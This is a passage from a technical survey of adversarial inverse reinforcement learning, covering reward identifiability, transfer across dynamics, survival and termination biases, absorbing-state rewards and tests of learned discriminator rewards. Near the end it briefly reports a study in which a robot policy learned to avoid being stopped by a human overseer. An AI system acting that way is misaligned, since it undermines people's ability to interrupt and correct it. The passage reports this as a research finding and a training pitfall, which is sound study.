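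Comparing the actions' transition matrices can tell these cases apart. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the condition under which one expert's behaviour identifies a state-only reward, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as a rank condition. The test subtracts each of the other actions' transition matrices from the first action's and stacks the differences. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the stacked matrix has rank |S| − 1. The coin's buttons have identical transition matrices, so the rank is 0 and the condition is not met. With the three reliable actions, the rank is 2 and the condition is met.

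If the rows for each action were random and independent of the rows for the others, an environment would almost always meet this stricter condition too. But the agent could then jump from any state to any other in one step. A robot or a point in a maze can reach only nearby states in one step, so the random-matrix result is weak evidence about such environments.

### The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm

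Several researchers reported poor transfer with AIRL, and both 2024 papers attribute this to the algorithm that trains the policy. Fu and colleagues used TRPO, which learns only from the current policy's samples. Later users often replaced it with soft actor-critic (SAC), which also learns from stored samples of earlier policies and adds an entropy bonus with weight α. This improved imitation in the original environment. On four MuJoCo tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that AIRL learned faster and reached higher returns with SAC than with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy method similar to TRPO.

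The reward learned with SAC did not transfer well, however. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is optimal without an entropy bonus, the reward recovered with SAC is

r′(s) = r(s) + γ × (expected u(s′)) − u(s) + γα × (expected log π(a′|s′)),

where π is the expert's policy and a′ the next action. The last term lowers the reward of states that lead to places where the expert's choices vary. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, a state whose successor leaves the expert evenly split between two actions gets 0.62 less than one whose successor leaves no doubt. The expert's choices depend on the dynamics, so the reward does too.

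Their remedy is to learn the reward with PPO and then use SAC to train a new policy on it in the new environment, where SAC's exploration and reuse of samples are an advantage. They tested this hybrid on five transfers, with five random seeds each:

- from a maze with a wall on one side to a maze with the wall on the other
- from that first maze to one with several walls
- from a maze with two walls to the one with several
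- from the ordinary ant to the ant with two disabled legs
- from the ordinary ant to an ant with legs twice as long

In all five transfers, the hybrid came close to SAC trained on the true reward. Using PPO for both stages also worked well in the first transfer. Rewards learned with SAC did poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. The papers show these results as learning curves, without a table of scores. To check that the results did not depend on exactly when reward training stopped, Zhang and colleagues also trained new policies on six saved versions of the reward, taken between 4 and 5 million training steps for the maze and between 9 and 10 million for the ant. These policies did consistently well.

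The practical advice has better support than the explanation. Fu and colleagues also used an entropy regulariser, with weight 1 on the maze and 0.1 on the ant, and their state-only rewards transferred. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou repeat the experiment but explain the result differently. They argue that learning from old samples requires weighting each one by the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one, and that these ratios make the updates noisy. If the old policy chose two actions equally often and the current one chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, the ratios are 1.8 and 0.2, with a variance of 0.64. In an on-policy method the ratios are all 1, so their variance is zero. But standard SAC doesn't use such ratios, because it computes its targets with fresh actions from the current policy.

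Another possible cause is that AIRL's policy reward, f − log π, already contains an entropy bonus, so SAC counts entropy twice. A method that reuses old samples without an entropy bonus could help separate these explanations. Zhang and colleagues tried one, TD3, but its returns in the maze varied too much across ten seeds to do this. The procedure also departs from the theory, which concerns the state reward alone. As printed, the hybrid algorithm trains the new policy on the discriminator's full log-odds, which still contain the old policy's action probabilities.

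### When the expert cares about actions

State-only AIRL cannot recover the expert's reward if that reward is not a function of the state, even in a perfectly linked environment. Many real rewards depend on actions, such as those that penalize the energy a motor uses. If two actions lead from the same state to the same next state and one uses less energy, state-only AIRL computes the same f for both, so it cannot represent the expert's preference between them.

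If the actions lead to different states, the model can represent the preference but may attribute it to the wrong cause. In the example with A, G and T, suppose that neither G nor T gives any reward, action 1 uses no energy, and action 2 uses 9 units, which gives it a reward of −9. The advantages at A are then 0 for action 1 and −9 for action 2, the same as when G gave a reward of 1 per step. State-only AIRL therefore learns the same reward as before, 1 at G and 0 elsewhere. If the two actions swap effects, the expert rewarded for being in G prefers action 2, while the expert avoiding energy use still prefers action 1.

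| What the expert wants | Advantages at A before the swap | Best action after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| To be in G | 0 and −9 | Action 2 |
| To save energy | 0 and −9 | Action 1 |

An agent trained on the learned reward takes action 2 to reach G. If the expert wanted to save energy, the agent wastes 9 units. The advantage reward, which failed in the original example, works here. Recordings from the original environment cannot show which reward is correct, so restricting g to states assumes something about the expert that cannot be tested with the data.

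Cao and colleagues prove how much freedom remains if the reward may depend on actions. Choose any number v(s) for each state. There is then exactly one reward for which the observed policy π is optimal and v is its soft value:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v(s′)),

where λ is the weight of the expert's entropy bonus. In the example, with λ = 1, setting v to 0 everywhere gives the energy cost, and setting it to 9 at A, 10 at G and 0 at T gives the reward for being in G, up to rounding. In an environment with 16 states and 4 actions, the reward has 64 entries. The policy supplies only 48 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so 16 remain free.

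*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) studies this problem for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories. It characterises which rewards each kind of data cannot distinguish, even in unlimited quantity, and whether a later use of the reward can tolerate that ambiguity. Data are sufficient for a purpose if every change to the reward that they cannot detect is harmless for that purpose. Adding 5 to the reward at A is harmless if the user wants a policy for the original environment, but not if the new dynamics let the agent stay at A.

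When transitions are random, the recovered reward is ambiguous in a further way. Cao and colleagues point out that, in a fixed environment, a reward that depends on the next state is equivalent to its average over the possible next states. For example, if an action leads to state G half the time and to state T otherwise, a reward of 2 for landing in G and 0 for landing in T fits the data as well as a reward of 1 for landing in either. If the dynamics then change so that the action always leads to T, the first reward gives 0 and the second gives 1.

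### Demonstrations from several environments

Recordings of the same task under different dynamics can remove much of this ambiguity. In the example, an expert who wants to be in G changes to action 2 after the swap, while one who wants to save energy keeps choosing action 1, so recordings made after the swap show which goal the expert has.

Cao and colleagues showed that two sufficiently different environments, or two experts with different discount factors, are enough to determine a reward that depends on states and actions, up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues turned this into a condition that is easy to check. Each environment has its own policy, dynamics and unknown values v, but the formula above must give the same reward in both. With 16 states and 4 actions, this gives 64 linear equations in 32 unknowns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of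 these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, which is 31 here. The swap alone does not satisfy this condition. The matrix for A, G and T has rank 4 instead of the required 5, because nothing leads to A in either environment, so the reward at A is undetermined.

Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward cannot be fully recovered from any number of environments if they contain an exogenous variable, one that depends only on its own past, such as the weather. A farmer may enjoy sunny days, but because no action changes the weather, this preference does not affect the farmer's choices. Failing to recover it also does no harm in a new environment where the weather is still beyond the farmer's control. Rolland and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker goal than recovering the reward, and give a condition under which any reward that fits two experts leads to an optimal policy in a third environment.

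These results assume that the experts' policies are known exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that with a finite number of recordings, the same conditions no longer guarantee transfer. Suppose that in the example's second environment the two actions swap effects only one time in a hundred. A maximum-entropy expert who wants to save energy still chooses action 2 about once in 8,100 visits to A, while one who wants to be in G chooses it about once in 6,800. Telling them apart would take roughly a million recorded choices, whereas after a complete swap a single recording is almost always enough. For a reward recovered from limited data to transfer, the two environments therefore have to differ substantially, and in ways that affect the expert's choices.

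Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments. Their setting is one where changing the environment is cheap and expert time is expensive, as when a laboratory can vary the mass or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. The method has two phases:

1. The learner asks for demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is reliable enough to guide further choices.
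2. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would depend most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and updates the estimate.

They prove that after n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in the worst of the available environments is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. This rate does not depend on the number of environments to choose from. In other environments the rate is the same, apart from an added error that more data from the available environments cannot remove. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

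The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the size of the expert's entropy bonus is known. However, Villin and colleagues show that a wrong bonus adds only an error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal. In theory, the first phase can also be long, because the information it requires grows with the fourth power of the episode length, but a much shorter first phase worked well in practice. The guarantee does not cover AIRL as people use it, because neural network rewards are not weighted sums of known features.

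Sometimes the expert can demonstrate in only one environment, but unlabelled experience from the new one is available. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using this data. The usual method estimates the reward in the original environment and treats it as exact in the new one, so any error in the estimate carries over directly. The paper's coupled method solves the equations for both environments together. This removes the first-order effect of one part of the error, the amount by which the estimated values fail to satisfy the original environment's equations. Errors from estimating the original dynamics and from limited data in the new environment remain. Tests on a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

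With unlimited data, the two approaches give the same answer, so the coupled method uses limited data better but does not resolve the reward's ambiguity. Hao and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with the kind of anchoring assumption that economists use, in which the analyst fixes the average reward of a chosen policy in every state. In the example, an anchor that sets the reward of action 1 to zero everywhere would always yield the energy cost, even if the expert wanted to be in G.

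## How the reward formula favours long or short episodes

Most implementations of adversarial imitation implicitly count every reward after an episode ends as zero. If the discriminator's rewards are always positive, the agent therefore gains by prolonging the episode, and if they are always negative, it gains by ending it early. These incentives do not come from the demonstrations, and they can help or harm imitation.

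### Three formulas

Researchers usually turn the discriminator's output D into a reward with one of three formulas. GAIL uses −log(1 − D), and log D is a common variant of it. AIRL uses the log-odds, log D − log(1 − D).

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.105 | 0.693 | 2.303 | Always positive |
| log D | −2.303 | −0.693 | −0.105 | Always negative |
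| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.197 | 0 | 2.197 | Either |

All three reward formulas increase with D, so they rank individual steps in the same order. When every episode has the same length, the sign of the reward has no effect of its own, because adding a constant to the reward changes every policy's return by the same amount. HalfCheetah is one such task, since the simulated runner cannot end an episode early.

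Adding a constant to every reward can change which behaviour is best if the agent can influence when the episode ends. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, reaching the charger gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so the direct walk returns 0.81. If every step also gives 0.2, the direct walk returns 1.35, but a robot that never reaches the charger collects 0.2 forever, for a return of 2. This tendency to prolong episodes is called survival bias. If the episode instead continued after the robot reached the charger, and the robot stayed there collecting 0.2 per step, the direct walk would return 2.81 and would still be the best choice.

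Termination bias favours short episodes instead. Suppose a step left from square 1 sends the robot down a staircase and ends the episode, and every step now carries an extra reward of −1. The direct walk then returns −1.9 and the fall returns −1, so the robot does best by falling immediately.

AIRL recovers a reward only up to an additive constant, so even when recovery succeeds, the reward can produce the wrong behaviour if episodes vary in length.

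Gleave and Toyer treat an episode that ends as if it continued forever, with the agent in an absorbing state where it receives the same reward at every step. Setting that reward to zero is an assumption about the task. They note that the right value tends to be low when the agent has to stay upright and high when it has to finish quickly. They also warn that some network designs force the learned reward to have one sign until the episode ends. An algorithm can then solve a task regardless of what it has learned if the sign suits the task, and can never solve it otherwise.

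### Why a loop can earn more than the expert

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates survival bias with a three-state example. The agent starts in s1 and can only move to s2. From s2 it can move to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to s1. The expert goes straight to the goal, while the learner goes back to s1 once before finishing. The table shows the output of an optimal discriminator and the reward under GAIL's formula.

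| Step | Share of the expert's steps | Share of the learner's steps | D | −log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 to s2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| s2 back to s1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path returns 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78. The learner's path returns 0.693 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.693 + 0.97 × 1.099 = 2.44. The step back gives no reward, but it lets the learner collect the reward for moving from s1 to s2 again. Kostrikov and colleagues report the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477 because they use base-10 logarithms. This scales every reward by the same factor, so the ranking of the two paths stays the same.

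The expert's path would have the higher return only if the first step earned less than about 0.022, or if the discount factor were below about 0.73. Training the discriminator further does not solve the problem. If the learner loops more, the step to the goal becomes rarer in its data and that step's reward rises. But looping forever from s2 has a return of about 34.5, and the step to the goal would earn that much only if the learner took it about 10^15 times less often than the expert.

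This result is consistent with Ho and Ermon's proof that GAIL's objective is lowest when the learner matches the expert, because they assume that episodes never end. Their occupancy measure therefore includes the time an agent spends at the goal after arriving, which the usual implementation leaves out.

### Evidence of the two biases

Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well a policy can learn from the sign of the reward alone. They replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that output 0.5 for every state-action pair, so GAIL's formula gave a reward of 0.693 at every step. They used the Hopper task, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward and the episode ends if it falls. With no demonstrations and no learned reward, the policy scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, and outperformed behavioural cloning.

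The right baseline for a GAIL score on Hopper is therefore about 1,000, not the score of a random policy. GAIL matched the expert on Hopper in Ho and Ermon's experiments, so the bias can explain only part of that result. The bias cannot explain GAIL's results on HalfCheetah, where the episode length is fixed.

The same bias prevented learning on two tasks with a simulated robot arm. In one, the arm had to reach a given block as quickly as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. With GAIL's reward and the usual reward of zero after the episode ended, the policy completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour, even with 600 demonstrations recorded by people wearing a virtual-reality headset. It succeeded when Kostrikov and colleagues added a learned reward for the absorbing state.

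AIRL's log-odds reward can have either sign, but it tends to be negative early in training because an untrained policy is easy to distinguish from the expert, so D is low. At D = 0.1, each further step gives a reward of about −2.2, while ending the episode gives 0. Kostrikov and colleagues observed that the policy therefore often learns to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

The log-odds reward's incentive to end episodes early weakens as the policy improves, but it does not reverse on average. With an optimal discriminator, the learner's average reward per step is the negative of a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is below zero until the learner matches the expert, when it reaches zero. Until then, an average step gives less reward than stopping, which gives zero, although steps the learner shares with the expert can give more.

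### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues drop the assumption that the absorbing state has zero reward and use the discriminator to compute its reward instead. They add one number to each state vector, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 everywhere else, and set all the other numbers to 0 in the absorbing state. In both the expert's and the learner's episodes, the last step then leads to the absorbing state, and they add one step from that state to itself.

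In the three-state example, the absorbing step now makes up a third of the expert's steps and a fifth of the learner's. GAIL's formula gives a reward of 0.606 for the step from s1 to s2, 0 for going back, and 0.981 both for reaching the goal and for each step in the absorbing state. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying in the absorbing state forever gives a return of about 98. The expert's path gets there two steps sooner than the loop, so it returns 97.7, compared with 96.4 for the loop.

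The method also works for tasks in which the agent has to survive. If the expert never falls, its recordings contain no absorbing steps, so the discriminator gives the absorbing state a low reward. With AIRL's formula, the agent can then no longer escape negative rewards by falling early.

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test of this remedy in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, training more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated control tasks. In five of the tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones went with better behaviour. On these tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas without absorbing states, but the advantage disappeared when absorbing states were added, which suggests that it had come largely from survival bias. Orsini and colleagues call explicit absorbing states crucial when episodes vary in length. They also point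 out that each formula corresponds to minimising a particular divergence only if all episodes are equally long.

A learned absorbing reward cannot help if the agent cannot end the episode. In Orsini and colleagues' tasks with human demonstrations, a person controlled a simulated hand to open a door or hammer a nail, and stopped recording when the task seemed complete. The agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps, so it may have been unable to match the human data exactly.

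The absorbing state also makes training harder, because its value depends on an endless series of rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues estimated this value recursively, adding the current reward to the discounted estimate for the next step. They found that dividing the reward by 1 − γ instead was much less stable. *RAPID* (2025) reports the opposite for fast drone flight, where episodes often end in a collision or at the goal. Recursive estimates for the absorbing state often caused instability, and dividing by 1 − γ improved both stability and performance. The two results do not show which calculation is better in general, because *RAPID* builds on a different algorithm, *LS-IQ*, which learns the value function directly without a discriminator. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) introduced *LS-IQ* partly because earlier methods of its kind often handled absorbing states incorrectly.

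### Neutral rewards

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, object that a single absorbing state leads to the same learned reward whether an episode ends at a goal or in lava. Under GAIL's formula, a policy close to the expert earns about 0.693 at every step, or 69.3 in total with a discount factor of 0.99. A policy that walks into the lava loses at most the reward for that one step, about 1% of the total, and errors in the value estimates can easily hide this difference. They also argue that the method requires changes to the environment, which may not be possible, and that learning the extra reward may slow training.

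One proposal is to keep the usual zero reward after an episode ends and use a "neutral" reward, which can be positive or negative. The proposed reward is AIRL's log-odds formula, without the rest of AIRL. The argument for it assumes an idealised discriminator that gives a reward of R for the expert's action. Suppose the agent is one expert step away from finishing. It can finish and earn R, or it can keep alternating between a wrong action and an expert action without ever finishing.

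- If wrong actions earn 0, as with GAIL's formula, looping is worth γR/(1 − γ²). This is at least R whenever γ is 0.618 or more, so looping pays at any discount factor in common use.
- If wrong actions earn −R, looping is worth −R/(1 + γ). This is always less than R, so the agent should finish.

Ending the episode with a wrong action is also worse than finishing correctly, because it earns −R instead of R.

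Jena and colleagues tested the idea in five small grid worlds. *Empty* and *DoorKey* end only when the agent reaches the goal. The other three can also end in failure. In *GoToDoor*, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as success. In *RedBlueDoors*, the agent has to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode. In *DistShift*, the agent has to avoid lava. Each method had 1,000 short recordings, and the scores are success rates over 60 test episodes from three training runs. The constant rewards are what an untrained discriminator would give.

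| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Constant 0.693 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant −0.693 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned absorbing reward | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

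GAIL's formula failed on every task because the agent stayed in the environment until time ran out. A constant negative reward solved *Empty* without any information about the expert, just as a constant positive reward had partly solved Hopper. The neutral reward did best on all three tasks that can end in failure. It beat log D by only 0.04 to 0.12, which may be partly due to chance because there were only three training runs. It beat the learned absorbing reward by 0.21 to 0.71, but Jena and colleagues used their own on-policy version of that method, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues had also used off-policy training.

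The idealised argument shows that the expert's behaviour earns the most under a neutral reward, but not that an untrained policy will find that behaviour. An untrained policy takes mostly wrong actions, so its average reward is negative, and ending the episode stops the losses. The goal in the grid worlds was only about ten steps away, but a walking robot has to learn to balance before it can earn a positive reward.

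*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) found this weakness on six control tasks. The table shows results for GAIL trained with PPO and five recordings, without absorbing states. The expert scores about 1 and a random policy about 0.

| Reward | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | BipedalWalker | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
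| log D | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

Wang concludes that survival bias may be less common, and termination bias more common, than researchers had supposed. The choice of tasks explains much of this pattern. HalfCheetah and Reacher have episodes of fixed length, and all three formulas worked there. In the other four tasks, falling ends the episode, so a positive reward encourages the agent to stay upright. None of the six resembles the robot-arm tasks, in which the agent has to finish quickly.

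### Other reward shapes

Wang also tried five formulas of other shapes. Three of them, D, D² and the square root of D, stay between 0 and 1 and worked about as well as GAIL's formula on all six tasks. A reward of e^D, which lies between 1 and 2.72, is positive too, but it failed on Ant and scored only 0.56 on Hopper. Wang suggests that it gives too much reward to behaviour that the discriminator classifies as wrong. The results also depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm, as the neutral reward did poorly on BipedalWalker with PPO but very well with TD3.

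More recently, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a language model to search for a better formula. The model combined and altered existing formulas written as code, and the search kept those that trained policies closest to the expert on a small version of the game *Space Invaders*. After 200 candidates, the best was

reward = 0.5 × D × (tanh(x) + 1), where x is the discriminator's log-odds.

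This reward lies between 0 and 1 and is close to zero for behaviour that looks random. On that game, it raised the normalised score by 12.5% over GAIL's formula. It clearly beat all the standard formulas on other small Atari-style games and had the best average score on the robot control tasks. AIRL's formula and log D did poorly on the games. Chirra and colleagues think this is probably because these formulas give mostly negative rewards, which encourage the agent to end episodes early.

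The new formula still has survival bias, because it is never negative. In the three-state example, it gives 0.25 for the first step, 0.533 for the last and 0 for going back, so the loop returns 1.01, more than the 0.78 from the expert's path. Chirra and colleagues tested the formula on games, where longer survival usually helps, and on control tasks with a fixed length, but not on a task that rewards finishing early. Adversarial motion priors, covered in a later section, also use a reward that is never negative.

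*TAD* (2026), which trains a robot policy to imitate a larger teacher policy, still uses the log-odds as its reward, but without the parts of AIRL that recover a reward function.

### Fixed-length episodes

Another remedy is to give every episode the same length, so that the agent cannot gain by changing it. The documentation of the imitation library strongly recommends this for evaluating any method that learns a reward or imitates an expert, mainly because a rule for ending episodes contains information about the task. In CartPole, the episode ends when the pole falls, and in MountainCar when the car reaches the top of the hill. An algorithm can therefore solve either task by learning "a single bit", the sign of the reward, and its success there predicts little about tasks without such a rule.

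Learned absorbing rewards leave this information in place and, according to the documentation, only allow all algorithms to exploit it equally. By default, the library stops with an error if a user trains GAIL or AIRL on episodes of varying length. It does not apply this check to behavioural cloning or DAgger, which learn from individual steps. A user can override the check, for instance to study the bias, or when the rule for ending episodes is trivial compared with the task. The documentation's example is a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube and whose episode ends if it falls over. Even then, the user should disclose that the rule helps the learner.

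Fixed-length episodes usually make reinforcement learning slower than episodes that can end early, because the agent spends time in situations that it can no longer change. For example, a robot that has fallen over may lie on the ground for hundreds of steps. Chirra and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps for their control tasks but not for their games, where a fixed length significantly lowered performance.

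When a program stops an episode that could have continued, as at a time limit, it can treat the end as a truncation, meaning it still adds the estimated value of the next state to the return. This is not appropriate when the end is part of the task. A robot that has destroyed itself, for example, has no future rewards to estimate.

The difference between a true end and a truncation also matters outside adversarial imitation. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies how to improve an existing robot policy when a human can stop the robot. When training treated each stop as a true end, the policy learned to avoid being stopped, even with zero reward for doing so. It also drifted from the original policy, and its success rate collapsed. Treating the stops as truncations fixed this.

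## Do discriminator rewards track the expert's goal? The experimental tests

On Hopper, a policy trained with an untrained discriminator that gave every step the same reward reached about a third of the expert's score. A policy can therefore imitate fairly well even if its reward contains no information about the expert's goal. Some researchers regard the discriminator's reward as a by-product that guides the current policy during training and has no use afterwards. According to *f-IRL*, the reward from adversarial imitation cannot train a new policy from scratch, so users discard it.

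### The by-product argument

The argument is that the discriminator learns only to tell the expert from the current policy, that it may do so using features unrelated to the task, and that good imitation does not prove the reward was informative.

GAIL's reward depends on the current policy because the discriminator is trained as the best response to that policy. In maximum-entropy IRL, the policy is the best response to the current reward, so a new policy trained on the final reward should behave the same way. In theory, Finn and colleagues' structured discriminator removes the dependence, because its formula already contains the policy's probability and the learned part need not change as the policy improves. *f-IRL* accordingly lists AIRL among the methods that recover a reward.

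This reply applies to an optimal discriminator, but a real network only has to be right about the samples it currently receives. Once the policy stops making its early mistakes, nothing in the loss keeps the reward for them low, and including the policy's probability in the formula does not change that. Fu and colleagues kept samples from the previous 20 iterations for this reason, but a policy may stop making its early mistakes long before training ends, and those mistakes then drop out of the saved samples.

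Irrelevant features are a problem for both kinds of discriminator. If the lamp in the corridor was on during every recording and is off whenever the learner runs, the discriminator can identify the expert by the lamp alone. It then outputs a value near 0 for everything the learner does, so GAIL's reward is about 0 for a step in either direction. AIRL's function f would be equally low for both steps, and the policy would get only its entropy bonus, which encourages random actions. If the lamp is on equally often in both sets of data, an optimal discriminator ignores it. The risk comes from differences in recording conditions and from small datasets, where accidental details can also identify the expert.

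Supporters of AIRL accept that good imitation is weak evidence about the reward, and Fu and colleagues tested theirs by training new policies on it. Four kinds of experiment give more direct evidence:

- **Retraining in the same environment.** Researchers freeze the final reward and train a new policy on it from scratch.
- **Retraining under changed dynamics.** The new policy has to reach the old goal in a different way, so a reward that only favours the expert's old actions fails.
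- **Measuring the distance to the true reward.** This needs no new policy, but it does need a task whose true reward is known.
- **Finding out which inputs drive the reward.** A reward can pass the other tests by luck if the features it depends on happen to go along with the goal.

### Retraining in the same environment

Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, tested whether discriminators forget. They trained GAIL on HalfCheetah and saved the discriminator every five iterations. They also trained a separate policy on the true reward and kept its data from every iteration, which ranged from beginner to expert behaviour. Each saved discriminator then classified and scored all this data.

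The early discriminators recognised poor behaviour well, but the final ones no longer did and rewarded it more than good behaviour. A new policy starts out behaving poorly, so the final reward would mislead it from the beginning. When Luo and colleagues trained new policies on GAIL's final reward in four MuJoCo tasks, none reached the expert's level. The forgetting experiment used only GAIL, so these results are evidence against unstructured discriminators in particular.

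Their own method, DARL, retains the information by keeping all the saved discriminators, about 100 in a 500-iteration run, and averaging their rewards. In the corridor, an early GAIL discriminator gives a reward of 0.74 for stepping right from square 1 and 0 for stepping left. Suppose the discriminator at convergence gives 0.69 for right and 0.9 for left. A new policy trained only on this final discriminator would step left into the wall forever. Averaging the two discriminators' rewards gives about 0.71 for right and 0.45 for left, so a policy trained on the average would step right.

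In the original environments, DARL's averaged reward trained new policies to the expert's level on three of the four tasks. On Hopper, it worked better without the restriction on the discriminator's inputs described below. DARL uses GAIL's reward formula and an ordinary classifier, so its success shows that the by-product argument is too strong even for unstructured discriminators. The whole series of discriminators can be informative even when the last one is useless as a reward.

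The f-IRL method also uses an ordinary discriminator but stores what it learns in a separate network. At each iteration, it trains a discriminator on states, and D/(1 − D) gives the ratio of the expert's visits to the policy's, ρ_E(s)/ρ(s). The method then updates a reward network r(s). In the version that minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, the update to the network's weights is proportional to

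covariance of [Σ ρ_E(s)/ρ(s)] and [Σ ∂r(s)],

where each sum runs over the states of one trajectory, ∂r is the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights, and the covariance is taken across the policy's trajectories. If the expert visits the states on a trajectory more often than the policy does, the reward for them rises. When the policy matches the expert, every ratio is 1 and the covariance is 0, so the reward stops changing and keeps what it has learned. The discriminator ends up uninformative, as GAIL's does, but by then it has done its work.

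*f-IRL* gave each method one expert recording per task, froze the reward each method learned, and trained a new policy on it with SAC. It reports the new policy's return as a share of the expert's.

| Source of the reward | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| AIRL | Not tested | Not tested | −0.03 | Not tested |

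AIRL has only one score because the policies trained alongside its reward reached at most 0.01 of the expert's return on the other three tasks. On HalfCheetah they reached 0.19, so the imitation was already poor before anyone froze the reward. This version of AIRL was state-only, used SAC in place of TRPO, and did badly even after extensive tuning. Luo and colleagues got much better imitation from state-only AIRL with PPO, which matched or beat the expert on HalfCheetah and reached about 92% of the expert's return on Ant. However, they had eight recordings per task, and their HalfCheetah expert scored 3,930, compared with 12,427 for the expert in *f-IRL*. The score of −0.03 is evidence against one implementation under hard conditions, but only weak evidence about structured discriminators in general.

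The most recent comparison also trained new policies with SAC. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes LFIRL, which uses no discriminator. LFIRL first clones the expert with a diffusion policy, a diffusion model that generates actions. This policy learns how the log-probability of an action changes as the action changes. For a maximum-entropy expert, the soft Q-value changes in the same way, so the method can recover each action's Q-value up to an added term that depends only on the state. It then chooses these terms and computes the soft values and the reward, Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

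LFIRL has to choose the values v(s), which Cao and colleagues proved can be chosen freely when one expert acts in one environment. Chen and colleagues choose them to keep the rewards small and to make the value of absorbing states zero. The demonstrations do not determine this choice, so LFIRL, like AIRL, does not resolve the ambiguity.

The experiments compared LFIRL with methods including AIRL and two versions of GAIL that use a diffusion model in the discriminator, DRAIL and DIFO. The tasks were three sizes of PointMaze, in which a point has to reach a goal, and Franka Kitchen, in which a robot arm has to complete four subtasks. Each maze had 2,000 demonstrations and the kitchen had 19, and scores were averaged over five runs. LFIRL had the best or nearly the best final score in most settings. The final scores appear only in charts, so it is hard to say how far behind AIRL was. The methods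 also differed in more than the discriminator, so even a large gap would not show that the discriminator was the cause.

### Retraining under changed dynamics

AIRL's results on the maze and the disabled ant were the first tests of this kind. *f-IRL* reports two new scores on the same ant task, 141.1 for f-IRL and 145.5 for maximum-entropy IRL, both slightly above AIRL's 130.3. Its scores for AIRL and the true reward are identical to Fu and colleagues' and probably come from their paper, so it is not an independent replication of AIRL. The two new scores show that methods with a fixed state reward and no shaping function also reach less than half of the true reward's score, so AIRL's shortfall on this task is not specific to adversarial training.

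Luo and colleagues ran a broader test with changed gravity. They learned rewards at normal gravity on four MuJoCo tasks, then froze each reward and used it to train a new policy with PPO. For this training, they drew 20 values of gravity between 5.3 and 18 (Earth's is about 9.8) and picked one at random for each new trajectory. After every update, they checked whether the policy had improved under both the learned and true rewards or under neither. A reward's consistency is the share of updates that met this condition, which would be about half for a reward unrelated to the true one.

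| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARL | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
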